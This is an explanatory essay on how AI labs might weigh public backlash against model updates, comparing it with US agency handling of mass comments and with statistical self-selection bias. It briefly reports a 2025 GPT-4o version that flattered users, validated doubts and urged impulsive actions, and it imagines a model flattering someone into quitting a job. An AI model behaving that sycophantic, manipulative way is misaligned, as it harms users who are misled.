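# Reading public backlash as evidence when deciding how AI models should behave

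## What is a backlash against an AI model, and what could it be evidence of?

Labs, the companies that train and release AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, revise their products many times a year. Most revisions draw little public reaction, but occasionally one sets off a backlash, a sudden wave of public complaint from people who want the change undone. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older models with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, a popular older model.

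Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mixture of complaints that month. Some users had lost a workflow they relied on for their jobs. Some suspected the company of sending their questions to cheaper models. Others mourned a personality, and the lack of warning made it worse. A company in this position has to work out what the complaints show about the model, and whether the people complaining resemble the far larger number who have posted nothing.

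### How a lab changes a model

Model behaviour means how a model answers, including its tone, refusals, agreeableness and reliability. A lab can change this behaviour in several ways, and users often cannot tell which one it has used.

Further training changes a model most deeply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers take a base model that has learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same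 name. Such an update often combines many small adjustments, so it is hard to trace a complaint to any one of them.

Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the lab places at the start of every conversation, is quicker. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company, which makes Claude, periodically revises these instructions for its own apps, but that the revisions do not apply to developers who connect to the model directly. Two people using the same model on the same day can therefore see different behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to make an updated model flatter users less. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

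Complaints about a model can also come from a change in its settings. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also shortened a third setting, "Extended", by mistake and did not restore it until February 4. A user who complained in those weeks that the model was putting in less effort would have been right, even though the model had not changed.

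GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT as a group of models behind a router, software that decides whether a faster or a slower model answers each question. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its difficulty and what the user asks for, according to OpenAI's system card, the technical description that accompanies a release. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many blamed the router for weak answers at launch. By October 2025 OpenAI was also using the router to move conversations with signs of acute distress to models it judged better at handling them.

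Last, a lab can retire a model. The amount of notice varies. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users about two weeks in early 2026. That May, it gave GPT-4.5 users 30 days and o3 users 90 days. Caswell (2026) points out in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement almost never means deletion, since some models leave the app but keep running behind the scenes. That is why protesters can ask for a model back and sometimes get it.

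### Where reactions reach the lab

Users can press thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, or choose between two answers side by side. Before a full launch, a lab may run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the lab compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Labs can also get feedback from ordinary use, even when users write no comments. OpenAI, for example, trains its router partly on when users switch from one model to another.

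Other reactions take more effort. A support ticket usually describes a particular problem. Posts and petitions are public, so other users can join in and copy the wording. A cancelled subscription costs the lab money, but the user may not give a reason. In a survey, the lab chooses whom to ask but cannot make them reply.

These channels differ most in whom they include. People who file tickets, sign petitions or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down chose to give their opinion, and they may differ from those who stayed silent, a problem statisticians call self-selection. Usage records and A/B tests also include people who never meant to express an opinion, but they only show what people do, so the lab has to guess why. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o days after launch, even though users in a small A/B test had seemed to like it.

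### When a complaint counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives this as the "Weak Likelihood Principle", and it follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The strength of the evidence is a ratio. Write H for the claim and E for the observation:

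odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose that before looking at any feedback, a lab puts the chance that an update damaged a model's ability to write code at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that an angry thread follows 90 percent of damaging updates and 60 percent of harmless ones, because some people dislike any change. A thread is then 1.5 times as likely after a damaging update, so seeing one should raise the lab's estimate only from 20 percent to about 27. Seeing no thread would be stronger evidence. That happens after 10 percent of damaging updates and 40 percent of harmless ones, so it should cut the odds to a quarter of what they were and the chance to about 6 percent.

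Code in the thread that other users ran and saw fail would be stronger evidence than the number of complaints. If such code appears after half of damaging updates and only one in twenty harmless ones, it is ten times as likely after a damaging update, and finding it raises the chance that the update was damaging to about 71 percent.

A very large protest is rare, but rarity alone doesn't make it stronger evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, James Hawthorne compares two observations, one of them a thousand times likelier than the other under each of two rival hypotheses. He shows that both observations support either hypothesis over its rival equally well. A large user base also makes some complaints almost certain. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and if one in 100,000 of them posts angrily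 after any change, whatever it is, that is 7,000 angry posts.

For a real backlash, the two probabilities are rough estimates, since they depend on how often loud protests follow both good and bad updates. Some statisticians would decline to calculate with such rough estimates. The comparison is still worth making, because the lab has to consider how likely the same posts would be if the claim were false.

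### Four claims that a protest may support

That question has no answer until somebody says what the claim is, and a protest usually carries several.

A backlash could be evidence that the model has a fault, meaning that it gets wrong what it used to get right or behaves in a way its maker did not intend. The number of complaints hardly matters here, because a single user can be the first to find a fault, and the lab can test the report by running the same request on the old and new versions.

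A different claim is that many users would prefer something else. This claim is about a proportion of users, so the evidence for it depends heavily on who is speaking. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* said in April 2025 that no single default can suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Some users will sincerely want the alternative whatever the lab chooses, so finding such users is little evidence of how many there are.

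Protesters may also claim that the change is harming some users. This is easier to establish than a claim about most users, but it requires evidence that the change caused the harm, since a person in distress may have been in distress before the update. Users may also like a harmful model, and a lab that treats popularity as proof of safety will miss such cases. OpenAI said the April 2025 version of GPT-4o validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, yet test users had seemed to like it.

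The remaining claim is that the lab acted unfairly by giving no warning, hiding what it was doing or leaving people no alternative. A change can be a clear improvement and still be unfair in this way. The lab already has most of the evidence, because it knows what it announced and when. OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had given too little information in its release notes. But the lab may not know how much the lack of notice hurt users until it sees their anger.

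Take an invented post from a bookkeeper:

> Since Tuesday's update it drops the last column of every table I paste in. I had to redo two client reports. Nobody warned us, everybody hates this version, and I've hardly slept all week.

The post is strong evidence of a fault, because people who merely dislike a new version do not usually invent a missing last column, and an engineer can check for the fault in minutes. It is almost no evidence that most users prefer the old version, since an annoyed person would write "everybody hates this" whether the true share was 2 percent or 60. It is moderate evidence of harm. The lost work is believable, and more so once the engineer has reproduced the fault, but the lost sleep could have other causes. To judge whether the change was fair, the lab can look up its own announcements. If it did give notice, the post shows only that the notice failed to reach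 this user.

Now suppose 5,000 people paste the same text. Their messages add almost no evidence of a fault, because the engineer's test had already settled that question. They add a little evidence about what people prefer, but far less than 5,000 independent opinions would, since one organiser with a mailing list could have produced them all. US government agencies have received bulk messages like these for decades.

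### How US agencies take comments

When a federal agency wants to make a rule, on air pollution or internet service for instance, it normally has to follow a procedure called notice and comment. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the agency publishes notice of its proposal and gives "interested persons" the chance to send "written data, views, or arguments". It must then consider the relevant material and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. The agency can skip these steps for good cause, such as an emergency, if it explains why.

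Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, usually for 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The agency must base its decision on the comments and the scientific data, expert opinion and facts it has gathered, not on the number of comments for or against the rule. It must also respond to the major criticisms. A single comment with persuasive new data can lead the agency to change or drop the rule, but it need not do so just because many people object without giving reasons.

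The internet made commenting cheap, and three kinds of comment now give agencies trouble. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defines them:

- In a mass comment campaign, an organisation arranges for many people to send identical or nearly identical comments.
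- A computer-generated comment is one whose substance software wrote, with no person composing it.
- A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not send it. The report's own word is "malattributed".

Form letters, machine-written comments and comments under false names differ in who organised the comment, who wrote it and whose name is on it, so they shouldn't be lumped together as fakes, as they often are. Somebody who signs a campaign group's form letter may mean every word. A real person can read a comment that software drafted and send it under their own name, and a forgery can be typed by hand. Each kind also weakens the evidence differently. Copying makes the voices less independent, and false names make any head count meaningless. Machine authorship casts doubt on whether a person holds the view at all, though an argument that software wrote can still be correct.

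All three worries arose when the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla et al., 2022) reports that almost 22 million comments had arrived by the deadline and that only about 6 percent were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. New York's Attorney General concluded that 9.3 million comments used false identities and that a single submitter sent over seven million of them.

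Balla and colleagues nonetheless judged that such comments were not a crisis, and knew of no widespread harm to the rules themselves. But they wrote some months before ChatGPT's release made fluent, varied text very easy to produce. They were also judging a procedure in which the number of comments does not decide the outcome, a protection that a lab lacks if it reacts to upvotes and signature counts.

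### How far the comparison goes

The public feedback an AI lab receives has the same problems as the public comments an agency receives. Anyone can contribute, and contributors select themselves. Organisers can supply the wording, and people can use software to send many messages with almost no effort.

The Administrative Procedure Act binds federal agencies, not private companies, so a lab can change a model before hearing what the public thinks. A backlash therefore has one advantage as evidence, because users have already tried the new version and can report what happened, whereas people who comment on a proposed rule are mostly predicting its effects. But the Act doesn't require the lab to reply to those users. OpenAI voluntarily revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, partly in response to public input in September 2025.

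Labs keep support tickets, ratings and test results private, so outsiders cannot check whether a lab has interpreted them fairly. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, for example, it stated that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and readers could not verify the figure.

That figure also shows the lab's great advantage over a regulator, which can seldom directly observe how the majority who don't complain live with a rule. A lab can see which models people pick, how often they come back and what they do when half of them get a different version. It can undo a mistake within days or offer two versions to people who want different things, while a regulation generally sets the same rule for everyone it covers.

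Dissatisfied users can switch to a competing model the same day, while people subject to a federal rule can rarely avoid it without giving up the activity it governs. When users leave, the lab gets evidence that is harder to fake than a signature, and a financial reason to listen, especially to paying users. Departures also skew the lab's later evidence, because people who left over the change no longer appear in its usage figures.

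## How do government agencies weigh comments that arrive in bulk?

US law gives agencies no formula for weighing ten thousand copies of the same letter. The Administrative Conference of the United States notes in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that agencies must consider the "relevant matter presented" and that courts check whether they have answered any comment that raises a significant issue. If an agency ignores a well-supported objection, a court can strike down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious".

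When 50,000 people send an agency the same letter making one argument, the agency has to answer that argument only once, with the same answer it would have to give if one person had written.

Whether a point is relevant depends on the statute the agency is carrying out. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson gives an example in a statement that ACUS published with its advice. An agency deciding whether a species is endangered must assess its habitat and chances of survival, so the public's affection for the animal is not directly relevant. But the Bureau of Land Management must balance mining and logging against recreation and scenic value, so it has to weigh comments from people who say they love a particular valley.

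Reading all the comments takes a lot of work, even when the agency doesn't count them as votes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number, the national limit on fine particles in the air. The "concise general statement" that the Act requires ran to 200 pages.

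### What Recommendation 2021-1 advises

ACUS adopted its advice, Recommendation 2021-1, in June 2021. Agencies may ignore any of the recommendation's 17 points, which are not binding (ACUS, *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2021).

Agencies that receive mass comments should use software to group duplicates while keeping an accurate count. An agency may post one example of a form letter instead of every copy, but it should explain how it chose what to post and how people can check that their comments arrived. Any total it reports should include the copies, and if it has the resources, it should also report the number of copies separately.

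Brookings' *More than spam?*, a study of comment campaigns on rules the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, describes how agency staff used a plagiarism-detection algorithm to group matching comments, posted one "representative comment" from each group and listed how many submissions it stood for. A 2014 proposal on which waters federal law protects drew more than a million comments, about 90 percent of them identical letters from campaigns. Grouping those letters would leave roughly a tenth of the comments to read individually.

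The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises agencies to flag comments they know to be machine-written, or to store them separately. It also advises them to use a tool such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting the comment, though this doesn't establish who the person is or who wrote the text. An agency can still rely on a machine-written comment if it discloses this in the final rule.

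People who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to ask the agency to remove the comment or the name, even after the deadline. A false name does the most damage when the comment's value depends on who wrote it. When someone who claims to live beside a pipeline describes the smell, the agency learns something only if that person really lives there.

The Recommendation also tells agencies to publish their policies on all three kinds of comment and to put specific questions in their notices so that people know what information would help. But it does not address, according to a footnote, "what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments" on one side, so an agency that followed all 17 points would have a clean count but no guidance on how to use it.

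### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress has considered requiring agencies to follow part of this advice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), in its June 2026 text, would require agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments. An agency could post a single sample of a form letter but would have to state how many copies it received. Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments.

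The bill does not address comments filed under someone else's name. It checks only whether a human submitted a comment, not whether a human wrote it, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer would pass. The bill is as neutral as the Recommendation on how much the number of comments should count, since under one clause nothing in the bill affects how an agency considers a mass comment.

Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 13, 2026. On July 22 the House Oversight Committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19. According to Legis1, the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier version passed the House in May 2024, according to the Office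 of Congressman Clay Higgins, but did not advance beyond the Senate's calendar.

The amendments could make it harder to tell how many copies of a letter an agency received. The committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which drops both the single-sample option and the duty to state the number of copies. The summary of the approved bill in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) mentions neither provision. Readers could still count the copies if agencies posted each one with a label, but under Comer's text an agency that kept posting one sample, as the EPA did, would not have to say how many letters it represented. When the House debated the 2024 version, one supporter defended it by saying that agencies would still have to publish that number, according to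 Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*.

### Who organises bulk comments

How much an agency can learn from the number of comments depends on how they were generated. Judge-Lord (2021), in *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?*, collected millions of comments on federal rules from 2005 to 2020, used plagiarism-detection methods to match them to campaigns, and identified the groups behind each campaign. More than 80 percent of the comments were mobilised by 100 organisations, most of them public interest groups. Astroturfing, meaning paid or centrally run activity disguised as spontaneous support, was rare and appeared almost entirely in opposition to a large public interest campaign. It can still produce an enormous number of comments, as it did with the faked net neutrality comments.

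The EPA data show the same pattern. Of the 359 proposed rules that Brookings examined, 57 drew at least one mass comment campaign. Advocacy groups sponsored three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and their campaigns averaged 14,083 comments, compared with 6,556 for industry's. Industry lobbies the agency directly far more than advocacy groups do.

Most people who sign a form letter, then, are probably real and sincere. But the number who sign depends heavily on the organiser's mailing list and motives. Judge-Lord notes that groups often run campaigns to please their members or recruit new ones. In 2017 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, invited people to defend methane limits that the Trump administration was delaying. The group probably had little hope of success, but everyone who took part had to agree to receive its messages. Most commenters supported draft rules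 under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, a pattern that Judge-Lord attributes to the partisan leanings of the organisers.

The size of a campaign is more informative when compared with what the same organiser usually produces. The Natural Resources Defense Council's 20 campaigns in the Brookings data averaged 31,746 comments, but its campaign for the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power stations, produced 254,008. Thirty thousand comments from this group would mostly show that it had emailed its supporters again. Eight times that number suggests either that the issue moved supporters unusually strongly or that the group tried unusually hard.

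### Whether bulk comments change rules

Nobody can observe how a rule would have turned out without the public's comments, and Brookings concluded that its data could not show whether comment campaigns influenced the EPA. Other researchers have compared what commenters asked for with what the final rules contained.

In a 2020 study that Judge-Lord summarises, Steven Balla and colleagues examined 22 EPA rules and 1,049 campaigns, counting each batch of form letters from an organisation as a campaign. The agency was more likely to refer to groups' technical comments than to their form letters. Changes to the rules, such as which businesses they covered and when they took effect, also matched the technical requests better. Balla and colleagues concluded that "legal imperatives trump political considerations" when the agency responds to comments.

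The result fits the legal standard, but it doesn't show that the letters were useless. Judge-Lord objects that the same organisation often sends both kinds of comment. The Sierra Club's lawyers write a long technical submission while its digital team collects signatures meant to give the lawyers more influence. If they do, a researcher who looks for the form letter's wording in the final rule will miss the effect.

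Many campaigns also don't ask for a specific change that a researcher could look for in the final rule. In the Brookings data, only a quarter of advocacy campaigns mentioned a particular feature of the proposed policy. 57 percent of all campaigns asked the EPA to finalise the rule as it stood, so they got what they asked for when the rule didn't change.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split EPA proposals into separate obligations, such as a deadline, an emissions threshold or a duty to report, instead of analyzing whole rules. A language model matched 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed, and software compared each proposed obligation with the final text. The analysis covered 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 rulemakings. They counted an obligation as revised if the agency reworded it, changed its substance or dropped it.

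Agencies revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. The additional attention may not have caused this difference, since controversy, for instance, could lead a rulemaking both to attract many comments and to be heavily rewritten. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those with five or more commenters. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true odds could be slightly lower for those obligations or nearly three times as high.

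They also checked whether it mattered if comments supported or opposed an obligation. The EPA revised 68.3 percent of the 312 obligations that had at least one supporter and 62.3 percent of the 212 that had at least one opponent. If the agency were counting votes, opposition should have led to more changes than support. The difference runs slightly the other way, but it is small enough to be chance. The test is rough because some obligations had both supporters and opponents and so appear in both groups, and because "revised" covers any change, including one the commenter would have opposed.

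Form letters don't explain the overall link between commenters' attention to an obligation and its revision. About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to clusters of near-identical letters, and counting each cluster once did not weaken the link. Fan and Yao also found that commenters had addressed only 5.6 percent of the proposed obligations, so most revisions were to obligations that nobody in the sample had addressed. Other pressures, such as private meetings, White House review and the threat of litigation, presumably explain many of those revisions.

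An agency can also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Fan and Yao cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no corresponding change to the rule. A mention in a final rule is therefore poor evidence that a comment had influence, and the same caution applies when a company says it has "heard" its users.

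### The dispute over numbers

Three senior fellows of ACUS attached statements to the Recommendation. All three wanted it to address the question it had left open, but they disagreed about the answer.

Richard Pierce argued that rulemaking is meant to produce rules based on evidence, and that it is not and cannot become a plebiscite, or direct public vote. A comment that only states support or opposition gives the agency no evidence. Counting such comments doesn't measure public opinion either, because the commenters are self-selected. Pierce also worried that if people believe the side with more comments wins, both sides will keep submitting more, and the useful comments will become harder to find.

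Randolph May, who had taken part in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, agreed. He said the number of comments had often made it almost impossible to search the record for useful data. Both fellows wanted ACUS to consider discouraging form letters.

A related objection is that commenters may not have thought their preferences through. The legal scholars Cynthia Farina, Mary Newhart and Josiah Heidt argued in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2012) that agencies have good reason to discount such preferences. Someone who clicks "I oppose this rule" may not know what the alternatives are or what they would cost.

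Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a vote but argued that agencies should consider more than technical comments. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "views" as well as data, and many statutes direct agencies to weigh values. In the early 2000s, for example, the Coast Guard created zones in the Great Lakes for firing practice, which it considered justified and low in risk. It eventually abandoned them because of public resistance. Mendelson argued that a serious effort to collect comments would have revealed this resistance beforehand. A large volume of comments can therefore be a "yellow flag", a reason to find out why people object and how strongly. The agency owes these commenters at least a brief answer.

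Mendelson did not think that borrowed wording makes a comment less sincere. Companies hire lawyers to draft their comments, and people still treat the views as the company's own. It would be odd to hold a citizen who signs a campaign group's letter to a stricter standard.

Judge-Lord gives a different reason for paying attention to numbers, which is that campaigns provide "political information" about how many people hold a preference and how much they care. Lobbying groups make grand claims about whom they represent. The Poker Players Alliance, for example, told regulators that it had more than 840,000 members, many of whom had joined by signing up for a free online game. Persuading people to write in is harder than claiming to represent them, so a successful campaign makes the claim more credible. Officials also cite comment counts. In 2011 an EPA official told a House committee that more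 than 800,000 comments showed "tremendous public support" for a clean air rule, although Brookings notes that about two-thirds of them came from campaigns.

None of these writers wants an agency to adopt whichever option gets more letters. They disagree about whether 50,000 copies of a letter should make the agency do anything that a single copy would not. Pierce thinks they should not, while Mendelson would have the agency investigate. The studies of EPA rules can't settle this disagreement, because they describe how the agency behaved, and an agency that refused to count votes could still treat a large number of letters as a reason to look more closely.

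### Which arguments carry over to an AI lab

Suppose a lab makes its model less warm. It then receives 20,000 copies of a message asking for the old tone back, and 40 messages that people wrote themselves. Three of the 40 report that the new version refuses to discuss the side effects of common medicines. Everyone in the dispute would want the lab to test those three reports, but they would disagree about how to weigh the 20,000 copies.

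Pierce's points about statistics and incentives apply here too. The 20,000 are not a representative sample of the lab's users, just as form-letter writers are not a representative sample of the public. If the lab reverses the change because of the number, the next campaign will aim for 200,000. A lab may be more vulnerable to this pressure than an agency, because no court will overturn its decision for lack of evidence.

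The claim that bare preferences are irrelevant applies much less well to AI labs. It is persuasive when a legislature has already chosen the goal and the agency only has to work out the facts, as with the endangered species. No legislature has decided how warm a chatbot should be or how readily it should contradict its user. A lab can publish its own goals, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, but it can also rewrite them. When users say they valued the old tone, they are describing one of the things the lab has to weigh.

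Mendelson's argument is the better guide for choices of this kind. Users may know what they have lost through a change when the lab does not. The 20,000 messages give the lab a reason to investigate and to explain its decision, but they don't oblige it to restore the old tone.

Because no legislature sets its goals, a lab is also more exposed to pressure from well-organised groups, a danger that Mendelson did not have to consider. An agency can refuse such a group by citing its statute, but a lab that takes its users' wishes as its main guide has nothing comparable to cite. A model's behaviour also affects people other than its users. If it flatters someone into quitting a job, it may please that user and hurt the rest of the family. The lab would have firmer grounds for refusing if it had published its goals before the dispute began, though critics could fairly reply that the company wrote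 those goals itself.

The argument about unreflective preferences applies to some complaints but not others. Someone who has used a model all week can tell that its new tone is unpleasant without understanding policy. The argument is stronger when people like something that may be bad for them, as testers liked the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025. But a company could dismiss any inconvenient complaint as unreflective. It would be fairer to explain the trade-off to users and ask again, for instance whether they would still want the warmer model if it agreed with their mistakes more often. If most still said yes, the company could no longer claim that they hadn't understood the choice.

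For a lab, what Judge-Lord calls political information is mainly information about business and reputation. A large campaign may warn of cancelled subscriptions or bad press, which any company will want to know about. It indicates how much a change will hurt the lab, but the change may still be right.

AI developers also have less reason than agencies to take an online campaign at face value. Judge-Lord expects astroturfing to be rare in rulemaking partly because the organisers are established groups that deal with the same agencies for years and would lose credibility if officials caught them cheating. A protest against a model update can come from anonymous accounts with no reputation to protect, so the finding that most mass comments are genuine may not hold for such protests.

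## How many users does a loud protest speak for?

Even if every post in a protest is sincere and comes from a real user, with no organiser or automation, the posts could badly misrepresent what users think. People with a grievance are more likely to post than people without one.

In an invented example, a lab has a million users, and 20 percent of them dislike a change. One in 20 of the unhappy users posts about it, producing 10,000 hostile posts. One in 1,000 of the other 800,000 users posts something neutral or friendly, producing 800 posts. Unhappy users post at 50 times the rate of everyone else, so about 93 percent of the posts are hostile even though 80 percent of users don't mind the change.

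### Why the posts cannot reveal the true share

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds:

odds that a post is hostile = odds that a user dislikes the change × ratio of posting rates

In the example, the odds that a user dislikes the change are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 12.5 to 1 that a post is hostile. The lab can count the posts, so it knows the 12.5, but many combinations of the other two numbers would produce it. If 93 percent of posts are hostile, the true share of unhappy users could be any of these:

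| Posting rate of unhappy users, compared with the rest | Users who dislike the change |
|---|---|
| The same | 93% |
| 5 times as high | 71% |
| 10 times as high | 56% |
| 50 times as high | 20% |
| 200 times as high | 6% |
| 1,000 times as high | 1% |

Collecting more posts doesn't narrow the range, since ten times as many posts at the same rates would still be 93 percent hostile. The lab lacks information about people who posted nothing and has to get it some other way, such as by surveying a random sample of users.

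A ratio from an earlier protest may not apply to the next one. People who have lost a personality they were fond of may post far more readily than people who have to wait longer for an answer. If 93 percent of posts about the lost personality are hostile and 80 percent of posts about the longer wait are, the longer wait could still be the less popular change.

The posts do set a minimum for how many users object. If each of the 10,000 hostile posts came from a different person, at least 1 percent of users dislike the change. That disproves a claim that nobody minds, and at a large lab 1 percent can be millions of people. The posts provide very little evidence of what the majority thinks.

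### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly what determines the error of a self-selected sample:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The error is the average opinion among people who responded, minus the average among all users. If a user who dislikes the change counts as 1 and anyone else counts as 0, each average is simply the share who dislike it. The other symbols have these meanings:

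- N is the number of users and n is the number who responded. The square root is large when few people respond and falls to zero when everyone does.
- σ, the standard deviation, measures how widely opinion is spread among all users. For a yes-or-no opinion it runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.5, when users split evenly. If 20 percent dislike the change, it is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.
- ρ is the correlation, across all N users, between responding and disliking the change. It is zero if unhappy users are exactly as likely to respond as other users, and positive if they are more likely to. Meng calls it the "data defect correlation".

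The error equals the covariance between responding and disliking the change, divided by the response rate, n/N. Writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations, and simplifying, gives the three terms. Because this derivation uses only algebra, the formula holds however people entered the sample, provided they report their opinions truthfully.

Suppose a lab has 100 million users and 20,000 of them respond, with a correlation of 0.005 and a spread of 0.4. The square root is about 70.7, so the error is 0.005 × 70.7 × 0.4, or about 0.14. If 20 percent of users dislike the change, about 34 percent of the responses will be hostile.

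In this case, a correlation of 0.005 means that unhappy users respond about twice as often as other users. About 3.4 in every 10,000 unhappy users respond, compared with 1.6 in every 10,000 of the rest. The correlation is small because almost everyone in both groups stays silent. Even if every response came from an unhappy user, the correlation would reach only 0.028.

Random selection typically keeps the correlation to around 1/√N, which is 0.0001 for 100 million users. The lab's correlation is 50 times larger. A sample's effective size is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so the 20,000 responses are only as informative as 20,000 ÷ 50², or eight, responses from randomly chosen people. A random sample of eight would also typically miss by about 14 points.

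### Why more responses barely help

If unhappy users keep responding at twice the rate of everyone else, 200,000 responses will also be about 34 percent hostile. The square root in the formula gets smaller, but the correlation rises from 0.005 to about 0.016, so the error stays about the same. Even if the correlation stayed at 0.005, the lab would need about 2.4 million responses to match a random sample of 1,000 people.

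The larger sample will look more trustworthy, though, because the usual margin of error assumes random sampling and shrinks as responses increase. With 200,000 responses instead of 20,000, the margin would be 0.2 points instead of 0.7, but the estimate would still be 14 points too high. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

A correlation of this size is realistic. Meng compared a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election with the actual result and found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, meaning Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. He calculated that at that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

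Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election had revealed the actual vote. Nobody can estimate it from the responses alone, because they contain no data on people who didn't respond. Similarly, a lab can't estimate the ratio of posting rates from its own feedback alone.

### A test with vaccination surveys

Researchers rarely get to check a huge self-selected sample against the truth, but the Covid-19 vaccination campaign gave them a chance. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. By mid-May 2021 all three were too high, and the largest was the furthest off:

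| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it recruited people | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Mail to a sample of home addresses | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from fewer than 10 randomly chosen people. The official count also had errors because states reported some doses late, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming it was off by 5 or 10 percent. The small survey did well because its organisers recruited from home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

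Part of the Facebook survey's error came from who answered. Adults with no more than a high school education make up 39 percent of the population but made up only 21 percent of its sample, even after weighting (counting some answers more heavily to correct the mix of people). They were also less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Census Bureau did weight its survey by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Its respondents must have differed from other Americans in some way that education and race didn't account for.

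The big surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising, because their estimates were only a few points too high in January and the error grew as the campaign went on. A biased source shows a trend accurately only if the bias stays the same.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses estimated vaccination less accurately than one with 2,700.

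The distortion is likely to be worse in a protest than in these surveys. The surveys' organisers sent out invitations, asked everyone the same factual question and tried to correct for who replied. Users who post about an AI model do so uninvited, usually because they feel strongly.

### How few people write most of the posts

So far we have assumed that each unhappy user posts once, but in practice a small number of people write most of what appears online. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* found that the most active quarter of American adult users wrote 97 percent of all tweets by American adults over three months in 2021. The median user in the other three quarters wrote none in a typical month. On TikTok, Pew Research Center (2024) found that the most active quarter made 98 percent of publicly visible videos and that about half of adult users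 had never posted one.

News comments show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, over 13 years. The top 10 percent of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the bottom 50 percent wrote 15 percent. These figures leave out readers who never commented. Participation was most unequal on the most popular stories and during presidential election periods. If AI backlashes follow the same pattern, prolific users will write the largest share of the comments when a dispute is at its biggest.

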